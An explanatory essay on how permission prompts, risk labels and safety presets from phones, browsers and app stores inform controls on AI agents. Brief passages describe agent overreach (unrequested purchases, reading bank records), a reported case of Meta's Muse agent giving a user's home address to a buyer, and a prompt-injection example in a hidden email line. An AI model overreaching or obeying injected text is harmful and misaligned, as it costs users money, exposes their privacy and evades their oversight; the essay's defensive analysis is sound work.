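# What permission prompts and consumer risk labels teach about safety presets for AI agents

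## What permission prompts, risk labels and safety presets are meant to do

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Agents now send messages, spend money, delete files and run code for their users, and many products let users choose how much an agent may do without asking. Permission prompts, risk labels and safety presets are meant to keep this kind of delegation safe. A permission prompt is a dialog that stops an action until the user allows or denies it. A risk label is a short standard mark or grade that shows a buyer or user how risky or costly something is. A safety preset is one of a few named settings, such as "cautious" or "autonomous", that each specify which actions an agent may take alone, which it must ask about and which it may never take.

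Permission prompts, risk labels and safety presets are all older than AI agents. Phones have long required the user's permission before an app can use the camera, browsers have shown warnings about dangerous sites, refrigerators have carried energy grades, and older browsers let people pick a security level from a short list. Research on how people responded to these measures bears on whether they change behaviour and what that implies for the presets that now come with agents.

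### An airport trip

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an assistant through a simulated day. In one part of the day, a traveller wants to get to the airport, and the assistant books a 6:00 AM ride for $35, as requested. It also tries to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the traveller's recent bank transactions, which might help with the trip budget.

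Each of these is a tool call, an action the agent asks other software to carry out. The language model only produces text, and a program around it turns that text into a request to the booking service or the bank. Any control has to act between the request and its execution. In a prototype Yan built, a small program between the agent and its tools forwards each call, blocks it, or asks the user about it.

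The lounge pass and the bank records are examples of overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Yan separates action overreach, such as an unrequested purchase, from data overreach, such as opening financial records to help with a budget. Neither has to be malicious or even unhelpful, and some travellers would be glad of the lounge. Authorization and preference can also differ when the user did request the action, since a traveller who asked for the ride may still want the assistant to check before it spends the $35.

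An agent can stay within its recorded permissions and still do something its user never meant to allow. This may have happened in a case reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer his home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer turned up late at night. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used an authorization it already had.

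Prompt injection can also lead to the same bad action. In this attack, someone plants text in a page, file or message to make an agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. Suppose the ride company's confirmation email contained a hidden line telling any assistant that read it to buy the lounge pass. The tool call and the dialog on the traveller's screen would be the same as before. Filtering out such text is hard because agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data" (Michael and Roesner, 2026, *How Agents Ask for Permission*).

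### When the user decides

Permission prompts, risk labels and safety presets differ most in when the user decides. With a prompt, the user decides at each action. The traveller sees the lounge pass, the price and two buttons, and so knows nearly everything relevant to that purchase. But the traveller has to be there to answer each prompt, and there can be many. In Yan's simulated day, participants who approved everything by hand answered 18 prompts, one for each action.

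A label helps people when they are choosing a product. A grade on the assistant's download page could warn buyers that the assistant spends money without asking, but it could not settle whether this traveller wants this lounge pass. In her 2008 paper *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Lorrie Cranor, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a related distinction between warnings, which call for immediate action to avoid a hazard, and notices, which describe something so that people can judge it for themselves. She also ranks communications from active to passive. An active one blocks the user's task until the user responds, while a passive one is available to anyone who looks but is easy to ignore. Permission prompts are at the active end, and most labels are near the passive end.

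With a preset, the user decides once, in advance, what the assistant may do. A "cautious" preset might let the assistant edit the calendar, make it ask before spending money and bar it from bank records. Michael and Roesner found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". A preset picks one of these for many kinds of action at once. Only "Always allow" and "Blocked" settle a decision in advance, because with "Needs approval" the user still has to answer a prompt.

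Many people will never open the settings, so they will keep the defaults, which are the settings that apply when the user has chosen nothing. Cranor strongly advocates good defaults, and thinks designers should prefer to have software act on its own wherever it is likely to make a better decision than the user. For example, early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they detected, while later ones repaired or quarantined the file automatically.

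A single policy fixed by the vendor would not suit everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a customer of a specialist travel agency who wants to share them more widely, and too loose for someone who never wants to share them. Some actions are bad enough that such differences hardly matter, and for those a designer can impose a hard limit, an action that the agent may not take under any preset. Akhawe and Felt (2013) describe a similar approach in browsers in *Alice in Warningland*. When a browser detects an attack with certainty, it shows an error page that users cannot bypass. It lets users decide whether to dismiss a warning only when the alarm might be false.

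### Notice, understand, care, act

Warning research began with physical hazards such as chemicals and machinery. Its standard account of why warnings fail is the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) describes how, in this model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver's attention must switch to the message and stay on it. Comprehension and memory come next, then beliefs and attitudes, then motivation, and finally, possibly, behaviour. For most purposes, the receiver's stages can be summarised as noticing the warning, understanding it, caring about it and acting on it. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) stresses that any stage can be a bottleneck that stops the process.

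People miss warnings more often than designers expect. Cranor cites an experiment in which 25% of participants said they had not seen the warning symbols in a browser toolbar, even after the researchers had told them to look. A prompt that blocks the screen avoids this problem, but people can dismiss it without reading it.

How well people understand a prompt depends heavily on its wording. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, list four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as "caution", the hazard, its consequences, and an instruction for avoiding it. A request for the traveller to approve a call to a purchasing tool contains none of these. A better prompt would name the $25 pass, state that the charge goes through at once, and explain that denying the request leaves the ride in place. Even then, warning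 about an agent's action is harder than labelling a chemical. The manufacturer knows that the acid burns, but the software that shows a permission prompt can often identify only the type of action, such as spending, and not whether this instance is a hazard.

People who understand a warning may still not care. They came to the screen to do something else, and they will carry on if delay bothers them more than the risk does. Offering a choice can also weaken the warning. One participant in a phishing study that Cranor discusses reasoned that the danger could not be very great because the browser still let them proceed.

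The last step is being able to act. Cranor built her framework on C-HIP and added capability because security systems sometimes demand things that people cannot do, such as memorising dozens of random passwords. In mid-2026 Michael and Roesner could find no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw a folder permission from a session, so even a user who noticed the permission, understood it and wanted to remove it would have been stuck. Cranor also added interference, since an attacker may hide or forge a warning. She cautioned that the steps are a checklist for finding failures rather than a strict sequence, since people skip some and repeat others.

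Invented round numbers show how the losses compound. Suppose 1,000 travellers see the lounge-pass prompt and none of them wants the pass. If 80% read it, 800 remain. If 75% of the readers understand it, 600 remain. If half of those care enough to stop what they are doing, 300 remain, and if 90% of the 300 manage to press Deny, 270 people avoid the purchase:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.27

Although no single step looks disastrous, 73% of the travellers have bought something they did not want. Wording that every reader understood would raise the number of travellers protected from 270 to 360.

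Some people who drop out of the chain may still not buy, although the multiplication assumes that they all do. If half of the 200 readers who did not understand the prompt press Deny because it is the larger button, that protects another 100 people, compared with the 90 that perfect wording would add. But on the prompt for the airport ride, the same large button would lead confused travellers to cancel their own taxi.

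### Reading an approval rate

The usual measure of a warning is its click-through rate, the share of times the user goes ahead after seeing it. For a permission prompt, this is the approval rate. The adherence rate is the share of times the user takes the safe course, so it equals one minus the click-through rate. Akhawe and Felt point out that a user who clicks through may have ignored the warning without reading or understanding it, or may have made an informed decision that the alarm was false or that the computer was safe anyway.

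Which explanation is more likely depends on how often the warnings are correct. A false alarm is a warning or block where no harm would have followed, and a missed danger is a harmful action that the control lets through. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, as Yan's prototype shows on a small scale. It used a language model to sort tools into categories, such as spending or deleting, so that a user's "never" rule could apply to them. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools in a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools outside it. When Yan sent the model's low-confidence cases to the user, the share of blocked tools that could get through without review fell to 11%, and the share of unnecessary prompts rose to 7%.

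False alarms may also contribute to people missing real dangers later. Wogalter and colleagues note that frequent false alarms make auditory warnings annoying. Weinberger (2016) argues in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a browser warning the user believes is false undermines trust in the browser and adds no security. People also become habituated, paying less attention to a signal they see again and again.

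The ideal click-through rate therefore depends on the warning. Akhawe and Felt reasoned that it was close to zero for malware warnings, because nearly all of those were correct. The ideal rate is harder to set for warnings about a site's security certificate, since a badly configured server can trigger them as easily as an attacker can. One view is that users should turn back even when these warnings are false, so that site owners have a reason to fix their certificates. Another is that a good warning gives people enough information to recognise a false alarm and dismiss it, which makes the ideal click-through rate for false alarms 100%.

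Prompts from agents are a more extreme case, because most of what an agent asks to do may be what the user wants. Of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, 11 were necessary for the traveller's tasks and 7 were overreach. A supervisor who judged every action correctly would approve 11 of 18, or 61%. So would one who approved all 7 overreach actions and only 4 of the necessary ones. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are overreach, a user who judges every request correctly approves 99%, and a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A high approval rate among users of a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code is therefore weak evidence of carelessness on its own. One has to know which requests they approved and which they refused, because a user who denies everything has perfect adherence but also blocks the necessary actions.

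Whether people follow a warning is an equally poor guide to whether they understand it. In *I'm trying not to get hacked*, a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, one participant facing a browser warning said she would click the link to continue, but when the researchers asked what the link did, she did not know. When she actually responded to the warning, she chose "Back to safety" (*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026)).

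Confusion also led to safe behaviour in the phishing study. Some participants took the browser's warning for a temporary fault and kept clicking the link in the fraudulent email, and Cranor observes that this mistake kept them off the fraudulent site. Safe behaviour without understanding also appears at scale. *Improving SSL Warnings* describes a redesigned certificate warning that raised adherence by nearly 30 percentage points, although most people still did not understand it. The researchers credited opinionated design, which makes the safe choice visually obvious.

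People who bypass warnings often have a reason. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) report on a survey of more than 6,000 browser users as they encountered real warnings. Users had many reasons for heeding or bypassing the warnings, and these varied with the situation. According to *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), a common reason for bypassing certificate warnings was that the user already knew and trusted the site.

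Understanding the options matters more for presets than for browser warnings, because a person confused by a browser warning can still press the safe button. A menu of presets has no equivalent unless the designer marks one, so a person who cannot tell "cautious" from "autonomous" is likely to end up with the default.

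## Android permissions: from the install screen to requests at the moment of use

Android has used two permission systems, and researchers have studied how people responded to each. Until 2015, Android showed users a list of everything an app could do before they installed it. Since then, apps have had to ask for permission while running. The older system resembles a preset, because the user decided everything in advance, and the newer one resembles an agent's permission prompts.

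### The install screen

In 2011 Google did not review apps before they entered its store, the Android Market, and relied on permissions to alert users to intrusive apps. An app had to declare a permission for each protected action, such as reading the contacts or sending text messages, and Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions. When a user pressed "Download", a final page listed the permissions the app had declared. Each had a large heading such as "Phone calls", a smaller label such as "Read phone state and identity", and a longer explanation that appeared only if the user tapped the entry. The user had to accept the whole list or not install the app.

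In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues used the steps of the C-HIP model to test this design. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements and ran a laboratory study with 25 people from the San Francisco Bay Area.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so in the laboratory study, researchers watched participants install a coupon app on their own phones. After each participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 participants who had previously installed apps without help, 4 (17%) had looked at the permissions. Another 10 had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and the remaining 10 (42%) did not know that the list existed. Two of these 10 had thought the page contained legal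 terms.

Three of the participants who knew about the permission list said they had stopped looking at it. Another participant had worried about apps that requested her location, but her concern faded because so many did. About 90% of apps showed at least one permission, so users could learn almost nothing about a particular app from the presence of a warning.

Understanding was poor too. Survey respondents answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every correct option and no wrong one. More than half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of what a permission did. They often guessed from the large heading. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents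 thought it let an app charge their credit card (27) as knew it let the app make calls (30).

The laboratory participants found it even harder to work out what an app could not do. The researchers asked them to review the permissions of an app they knew, then asked whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Eleven wrongly thought their app could send texts. One of them had some experience as an Android developer but did not know whether texting needed its own permission. Users can rule out an action only if they know which other permissions exist. A preset that describes only what an agent may do would leave its users with the same problem.

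A minority of users acted on the permissions they read. In the survey, 57% claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked the laboratory participants for details, 5 of 25 could describe such a case, and one of those five could not explain any permission correctly. Only 2 of the 25 had noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them. Felt and colleagues thought even a small group like this might protect others by writing reviews. All but three participants had mentioned reviews while choosing the coupon app, and six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles.

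*A Conundrum of Permissions* (Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues, 2012) suggests one reason for the lack of attention to permissions. All 20 users interviewed in Pittsburgh and Seattle believed or hoped that someone screened apps before they reached the store. Some described elaborate checks for viruses and copyright violations, none of which took place. A person who believes apps are screened can reasonably skip the permission list.

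Many of the interviewees said they read or skimmed the permissions fairly regularly. The behaviour Felt and colleagues saw in their coffee-shop sessions suggests less reading, and self-report probably explains much of the difference. The interviewees understood the permissions no better than Felt's participants did. When Kelley and colleagues asked them to explain ten permissions as if to a less technical friend, nobody understood all ten. One participant thought the permission to modify or delete the memory card's contents meant the card was nearly full. The page also made it easy to continue installing, because it had no cancel button and users could skip it altogether by double-tapping the price.

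### Choosing how to ask

Felt and colleagues suggested that the install screen name risks ("use your data plan") instead of resources ("full Internet access") and leave out permissions that do little harm. They advised against letting users grant permissions one at a time until users understood permissions better, because the extra choices would complicate the screen without giving users more control. They also noted that a list shown at installation doesn't show which feature needs which permission. But many studies had found that people click through security dialogs that interrupt a task, and Google had chosen the install screen for that reason.

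In *How to Ask for Permission*, also from 2012, Felt and another group of co-authors set out a scheme for choosing among four ways of granting a permission. The choice depends mainly on how severe the harm could be and whether the user could reverse it:

- **Grant automatically.** If an action does little harm or the user can easily undo it, the phone allows it without asking. Changing the wallpaper is an example.
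- **Use a trusted control.** If the user normally starts the action, the operating system can supply a button that the app cannot press by itself. Pressing a trusted shutter button both takes the photo and gives permission to take it.
- **Confirm.** If no such control fits and the action can wait for an answer, the phone shows a dialog at that moment.
- **Ask at installation.** This is the last resort, for serious actions that must go ahead when nobody is there to answer.

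*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) lists the 12 permissions that the scheme reserved for requests at the moment of use. These include reading the phone's location, call history and text messages, and sending texts. The paper also cites later work by Thompson and colleagues, who showed that an audit mechanism could replace requests for reversible or low-risk actions.

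Android has since adopted something close to a trusted control for photos. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) describes a photo picker that now lets the user select particular pictures and gives the app access only to those. Trusted controls cannot cover everything, though. Wijesekera and colleagues point out that apps use sensitive data far too often to tie each use to a tap, and that many legitimate uses do not start with the user. A navigation app, for example, has to keep reading the location while the driver watches the road.

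For the airport trip, the scheme would let the assistant add the ride to the calendar without asking, but would require confirmation before it bought a non-refundable lounge pass.

### Requests at the moment of use

Android 6, released in 2015, let users decide on each kind of access separately, which Felt and colleagues had advised against. The first time an app tries to use the camera, for instance, the phone shows a dialog. It then applies the answer to all of that app's later uses of the camera, unless the user changes it in the settings. Dialogs appear only for permissions that Android classes as dangerous, which it sorts into groups such as location, contacts and microphone. iPhones had worked similarly since 2012.

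Supporters of this design expected context to help. Someone who has just tapped a button to find their parked car can see why the app wants their location. At installation, people have much less context. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days. An app on their phones logged their permission decisions and immediately asked about some of them. When participants installed a new app, they were also asked which permissions they thought it would need. For the six most common kinds of permission, participants predicted correctly in only 7% to 20% of cases, and in most of the other cases they expected a request that never came.

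The new system took years to reach people. In March 2017 only about a third of Android users had version 6 or later. Even on newer phones, an app built for an older version of Android could still get all its permissions at installation. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found at least one such app on 62% of 4,636 phones in 2018, all owned by people who had installed a permission-checking tool. Developers had updated 28 of the 40 most common of these apps within the previous three months, so neglect does not explain this well. They may have had no incentive to switch or may have wanted to keep the easier access. When Shen and colleagues surveyed 180 Android users, 38% wrongly believed that such an app would ask again once it was running. Google Play later required new apps and updates to support the newer system.

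### Why people allow and deny

The participants Cao and colleagues followed made about 36,000 permission decisions and denied 16.7% of the requests. *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found almost the same rate, 16%, among 157 American users. Denial rates varied by permission and country. People denied 30% of microphone requests but 12% of storage requests, and average denial rates ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina.

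People's reasons were mostly practical, and the most common ones were the same in both studies. In the larger study, participants granted permissions because they wanted a feature that needed it (37% of grants), thought the app would not work otherwise (25%) or trusted the developer (23%). They denied permissions because they could always grant them later (27% of denials), did not use the feature (25%) or thought the app should not need the access (23%). Participants less often said they just wanted the dialog to go away. This is some evidence against the idea that people approve these requests without thinking, although many may be unwilling to admit that they do.

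Participants denied 26.9% of the requests they had not expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for country, type of permission, privacy attitudes and other factors. This is encouraging for prompts about agents, because overreach will often surprise the user too, but participants still allowed 73% of the requests that surprised them.

Cao and colleagues also report that explanations from the app roughly halved denials, from 15.4% to 7.1%. This result is less secure than it looks. Many apps explain themselves on a screen of their own before the phone's dialog appears, and a user who taps "Not now" there never reaches the dialog. The researchers found 540 such refusals but left them out of the denial rates, on the ground that only 15% of apps gave explanations. Yet those are the very apps on which the comparison depends. The study recorded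 about 1,800 explanations that led to a decision in the phone's dialog. If 7.1% of those decisions were denials, adding the 540 refusals gives

(128 + 540) / (1,804 + 540) ≈ 28%.

This calculation is rough, since one person may have refused the same app several times. Still, it leaves open whether explanations persuade people or only lead them to refuse on an earlier screen.

### What people still misread

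The newer dialogs give even less information about each permission than the install screen did. Shen and colleagues showed 359 Android and iPhone users four dialogs each and asked what an app could do once the user had agreed. Only 6.1% of all participants, and 3.9% of the Android users, answered all four questions correctly. As in the earlier quiz, an answer counted as wrong if it left out even one correct option. The two quizzes had different questions, so comparing their scores does not show whether understanding had improved.

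About 80% of Android respondents fully understood the location request, but only 8% fully understood the request for contacts. Nearly everyone knew that the app could read their contacts, but just 24% knew that it could also read the email address of their Google account. About three quarters didn't know that the phone call permission also gave an app access to the phone's unique ID, which can be used to track its owner. For the camera, 41% overestimated the access, thinking that permission to take pictures also let an app read the pictures already on the phone. Respondents tended to make more errors with groups that combined many permissions, although with so few groups the correlation was not statistically significant.

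Understanding seems to make people a little more cautious. In a second survey, 1,200 people decided on requests from three invented apps and then answered questions about the permissions. Among Android users, 58% of those who understood the calendar permission allowed a ride-sharing app's request for it, compared with 66% of those who did not. For an energy company's app that requested location, the figures were 74% and 83%. There was no significant difference for a restaurant app that requested contacts. The choices were hypothetical, and people who read dialogs carefully may be more cautious anyway.

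The same survey tested what other information would be useful in a dialog. Respondents rated it most helpful to know whether the app would use the data in the background, and least helpful to know what share of other users had agreed. Negative information about an app also changed more decisions than positive information.

### One answer for thousands of uses

Android's dialog appears once, but the answer applies to many later uses. In a 2015 field study, Wijesekera and colleagues found that a phone received a request for sensitive data about every 15 seconds, or about 5,760 times a day, which is too many for anyone to approve individually. Asking only the first time solves this problem, but a person who allows location for a map may also be allowing it for advertising.

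People do not seem to anticipate this. In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, participants viewed scenes from a mock app and said whether they expected it to use the microphone, location or contacts. They were much more likely to expect such use after a related tap than when the app was in the background. Seeing the app use one of these after a tap did not lead them to expect it to do so later in the background.

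In a 2017 study, Wijesekera and colleagues measured how well people's first answer to a permission request matches what they want later. For about a month, 131 people carried phones with a modified version of Android. Up to once a day, they saw a prompt about something an app had just accessed and answered whether they would have allowed it. In 60% of the 4,224 answers, they said they would have blocked the access.

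This is far above the 17% that Cao and colleagues recorded, but the two studies measured different things. A real dialog often appears because someone wants to use a feature, and they may lose that feature if they deny the request. The questions in the 2017 study came after the app had acted, and the answers had no effect on it. In 42% of cases the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and more than half of the questions concerned access to the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, from which an app can infer where the phone is. People may therefore approve most dialogs and still object to much of what apps do afterwards.

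The researchers then simulated Android's rule by checking each participant's first answer for a given app and permission against the same person's later ones. For the median participant, the rule was right about 85% of the time. Median accuracy was 93% for the 53% of participants who allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything. The other 47% varied their answers with the circumstances, such as whether the app was visible, and for them the rule was right only 64% of the time. "Always allow" on an agent's email tool similarly relies on the first message being a fair guide to the rest.

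Even 85% is probably too high. Wijesekera and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because Android also asks about requests that reveal nothing sensitive. Their 2015 study found that 79% of first requests were of this kind. A person may therefore say yes to a trivial request, and the phone will apply that answer when the app later takes sensitive data. They also report that the 2015 study found that asking at first use failed to meet users' expectations more than half the time.

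### Predicting the answer

Wijesekera and colleagues proposed that the phone should predict what each user would choose, handle most requests automatically and ask the user only when the prediction is uncertain. They trained a statistical model on their participants' answers, using details such as the type of permission, whether the app was visible and how the person had answered similar questions before.

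When the model relied only on other people's answers, its median accuracy in predicting a user's decisions was 67%. For users whose decisions depended on the circumstances, it was 56%, not much better than chance. After 12 answers from the user, about as many as Android's rule would have required, median accuracy rose to 96.8%. The error rate was then 3.2%, compared with about 15% for Android's rule.

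The improvement was smaller for the people who were hardest to predict. For those whose answers varied, Wijesekera and colleagues report that the model made 43% fewer errors than Android's rule. Since that rule was wrong about 36% of the time for this group, the remaining error rate is

0.36 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.20,

or roughly one decision in five.

Asking users only when the model's prediction is uncertain can still produce too many prompts, because apps request permissions so often. Liu and colleagues had proposed a system that left 10% of decisions to the user. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that this would mean a prompt every three minutes. Their own model produced at least one uncertain decision for 10 of the 131 participants, and they suggested limiting prompts for those people and accepting more errors.

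It is also uncertain how well the results would carry over to a phone that acted on the predictions. Participants' answers never blocked anything, so saying no never broke a feature. The researchers also assumed that no developer would try to exploit the model. A developer who knew that visibility counted in an app's favour could, for example, make the app wait until it was on screen before collecting data.

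### Taking permission back

Later versions of Android made a user's first answer to a permission request less final. *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors* (Cao, 2020) describes how Android 9 restricted background apps' use of the camera and microphone, and how Android 10 let users allow location only while an app was in use. Many people wanted such limits. In the 2021 study, participants with Android 10 chose the while-in-use option for two thirds of the location requests they granted. For 24% of grants across all kinds of permission, participants said they would have preferred to give access temporarily, and this was more common when they felt uncomfortable about the request.

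Android 11 added one-time grants for location, the camera and the microphone, which expire when the app moves into the background. It also began automatically revoking permissions from apps that the user had not opened for several months. One-time grants give users more control but can lead to more prompts, since the app has to request access again. Automatic revocation requires no action from users and is unlikely to inconvenience them, since it only affects apps they have stopped using.

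To remove permissions by hand, people have to go back to their settings, and few do. Cao and colleagues found that people made only 8% of their recorded permission decisions in settings. Of those, 40% withdrew an earlier grant, or about 3% of all decisions. Shen and colleagues interviewed 20 people, two of whom reviewed their settings regularly. When the interviewers had participants look at their settings, five quickly found permissions they had not expected.

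Prange and colleagues studied how people managed permissions after these features arrived. In spring 2022 they followed 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks. The participants had an average of 99 apps on their phones and knew little about what those apps were allowed to do. When asked whether a particular app had a particular permission, they recognised 49% of the permissions they had granted, wrongly thought 21% were denied, and did not know about the other 30%. They were right about only 34% of denied permissions.

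The logs nevertheless show 1,802 revocations, about 14 per participant in two weeks, although 84 of the 132 participants reported using Android's permission manager less than once a month. Taking part in a study about permissions may have made them more active. Android may also have made some of the changes, since the researchers' app checked permissions every two hours and could not tell whether the user or Android had changed them. Prange and colleagues think this was rare because, among participants with Android 11 or later, only 32 of 808 revocations affected apps that were not used during the study, and people with older versions changed about as many permissions in total.

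The participants explained 682 of the revocations. Most often they said they did not need the feature (357), and the next most common reason was concern about privacy (212). For 135, they said they had not thought about it. They tended to revoke permissions that an app could work without, such as camera access in a video app they used only for watching.

When an app's permissions changed between two checks, four of them changed on average, and sometimes the permissions of several apps changed at once. Prange and colleagues suggest that a phone could propose related changes while the user is changing permissions, because the user is already in the settings and willing to deal with them.

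## iPhone permission requests, the tracking prompt and app privacy labels

When an iPhone app requests permission, the operating system supplies the question and the buttons, and the app's developer adds a sentence giving the reason. Apple calls this sentence a purpose string. Android's permission dialog doesn't include one.

In Apple's developer video *Write clear purpose strings*, a member of the App Store review team says that reviewers try each app as a new user would, and expect the purpose string to state how the app will use the data and give an example. A navigation app whose purpose string was only "To use location" would fail. The reviewer suggests telling users that the app needs their location to choose a route and give turn-by-turn directions. The reviewer adds that a clear explanation makes people more likely to grant access, which gives developers another reason to write one.

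### When the party asking writes the reason

When Apple extended iPhone permission requests to contacts, calendars, reminders and photos in 2012, developers could choose whether to include a purpose string explaining the request. *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior* (Tan et al., 2014) found that only about 19% of requests in a sample of 4,400 apps included an explanation. In an online survey of 772 smartphone users, people were more likely to approve a request that came with an explanation, but its content made little difference.

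The choices in the survey were hypothetical, and the field evidence from Android, where users denied explained requests less often, has the gap described earlier. But if giving any reason at all raises approval, a developer with a poor reason gains about as much from writing one as a developer with a good reason. Apple's reviewers can reject a vague reason, but they are less able to tell whether a specific one is true.

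An agent that writes its own permission prompts would have the same advantage, and no reviewer would read its explanations in advance. A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any action, including one an attacker planted through prompt injection. In the airport example, the $25 price and the refund terms could come from the lounge's booking system, while "this will make your wait more comfortable" could come only from the assistant. A prompt that mixes the two kinds of statement makes it hard for the traveller to tell which parts anyone has checked.

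### A choice about tracking

App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which Apple began enforcing in April 2021, is the clearest case of a prompt that changed behaviour on a large scale. It controls access to the iPhone's advertising identifier, a number unique to each device that lets advertising networks recognise the same person in different apps. Users could already disable the identifier in the settings, but Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues (2024) note in *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission* that it was on by default and that most people did not know they could disable it.

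ATT reversed the default, so an app now receives a string of zeros instead of the identifier unless the user agrees. The alert reads "Allow [app] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?", followed by the developer's purpose string and two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rules for these requests. Each app can show the alert only once, and the phone stores the answer. Users can refuse every app in advance with a single switch in the settings. Apps may not reward people for agreeing or withhold features from those who refuse.

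Estimates of how many people agreed to tracking vary widely. Early figures, which the Italian competition authority also cited, ranged from 11% to 15%. EMARKETER's *Advertising is still recovering after a year of AppTrackingTransparency* reports a figure of 46% from AppsFlyer, an ad measurement company, up from a low of about 24% in the first months. Adjust, another measurement company, put the average at 38% in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

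The opt-in rates may differ partly because of what the companies counted. People who use the switch to refuse every app never see an alert, so a rate based on answers leaves them out. Suppose 40 of 100 users have done this and 38% of the other 60 agree when an app asks. The opt-in rate is 38%, but the app can track only about 23 of the 100. Rijo cites a more direct measure, an academic estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the share of trackable users in the United States fell from 72.6% to 17.9%.

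Even by the highest of these opt-in figures, 54% of people refused. Android users in the field studies denied about one request in six. Many of those who agreed did so because they wanted a feature or thought the app would fail without the permission, and ATT removes both reasons. A prompt can evidently lead most users to refuse when they lose nothing by refusing.

The comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to what users lose by refusing. The alert concerned a single practice that many people already disliked, and the word "track" may have put off some who would have accepted "personalised advertising". Most agent prompts also differ from ATT because denying a necessary action stops the user's task. The lounge pass is closer to ATT, since the traveller can refuse it and still get to the airport.

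### What developers wrote in the alert

The purpose string was the one part of the ATT alert that developers controlled, and they had a strong financial interest in how users answered. Apple's guidelines require the text to be clear and complete and forbid any offer of compensation. Mohamed and colleagues collected the alerts of 4,000 apps and sorted them with a text classifier that was 90% accurate on alerts people had labelled by hand. Of these alerts, 59% misled users, offered an incentive, used confusing terms or left out the purpose of the permission.

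Some apps also showed their own screen before the ATT alert. Automated tests on an iPhone reached the alert in 2,836 apps, and 273 of them (about 10%) had such a screen. One game told players that agreeing would not change the number of ads but would let them enjoy the game without the distraction of "random ads".

A survey of 114 iPhone users suggests that these texts affected what people believed. With some wordings, participants were more likely to expect rewards or better features if they agreed. Some did not know terms such as "identifier". Many also wrongly believed that refusing protected all their sensitive data, including their email address and location, when the operating system strictly protects only the advertising identifier. Millions of people may therefore have made the choice they wanted but overestimated what it did for them.

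Apple reviewed apps before release but let most of these alerts through. After the researchers reported their findings, Apple asked for the names of the apps and began an investigation.

### Effects on tracking and on the app market

*Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Kollnig and colleagues, compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple introduced the tracking prompt. Apple's system kept the advertising identifier from apps without permission. But the apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and many still collected details of the device that can be combined to recognise it, which is known as fingerprinting. Apple's rules forbid fingerprinting, but a rule in a contract is much easier to break than a technical block. An agent's controls can fail in the same way if a user blocks its payment tool but it can still buy things through a web browser.

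Advertisers nevertheless lost much of the benefit they had gained from the data. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) compared Facebook ads from the same advertisers and reports that users clicked 37.1% less often on ads that relied heavily on data from outside Facebook, relative to ads that relied on it less. The paper interprets this as a sign that the ads had become less relevant to the people who saw them.

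The losses were uneven. The University of Hamburg's *New insights into data protection and e-commerce* (2025) describes a study that found significant revenue losses in online retail, especially among small and medium-sized firms. The German advertising association ZAW (2026) reports that revenue at the worst-hit app publishers fell by up to 80%, but it represents the industry that wanted the rules changed. Few publishers responded by charging for their apps. According to PPC Land, a four-year study by the economist Reinhold Kesler found that ATT raised the likelihood of an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points compared with Google's store, or about 7 apps in every 10,000.

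### The competition cases

Apple also sells advertising, and it wrote a separate prompt for its own ads. Competition authorities in several European countries objected to the difference between Apple's prompt and the one for other companies, and to the number of times other companies had to ask users for permission.

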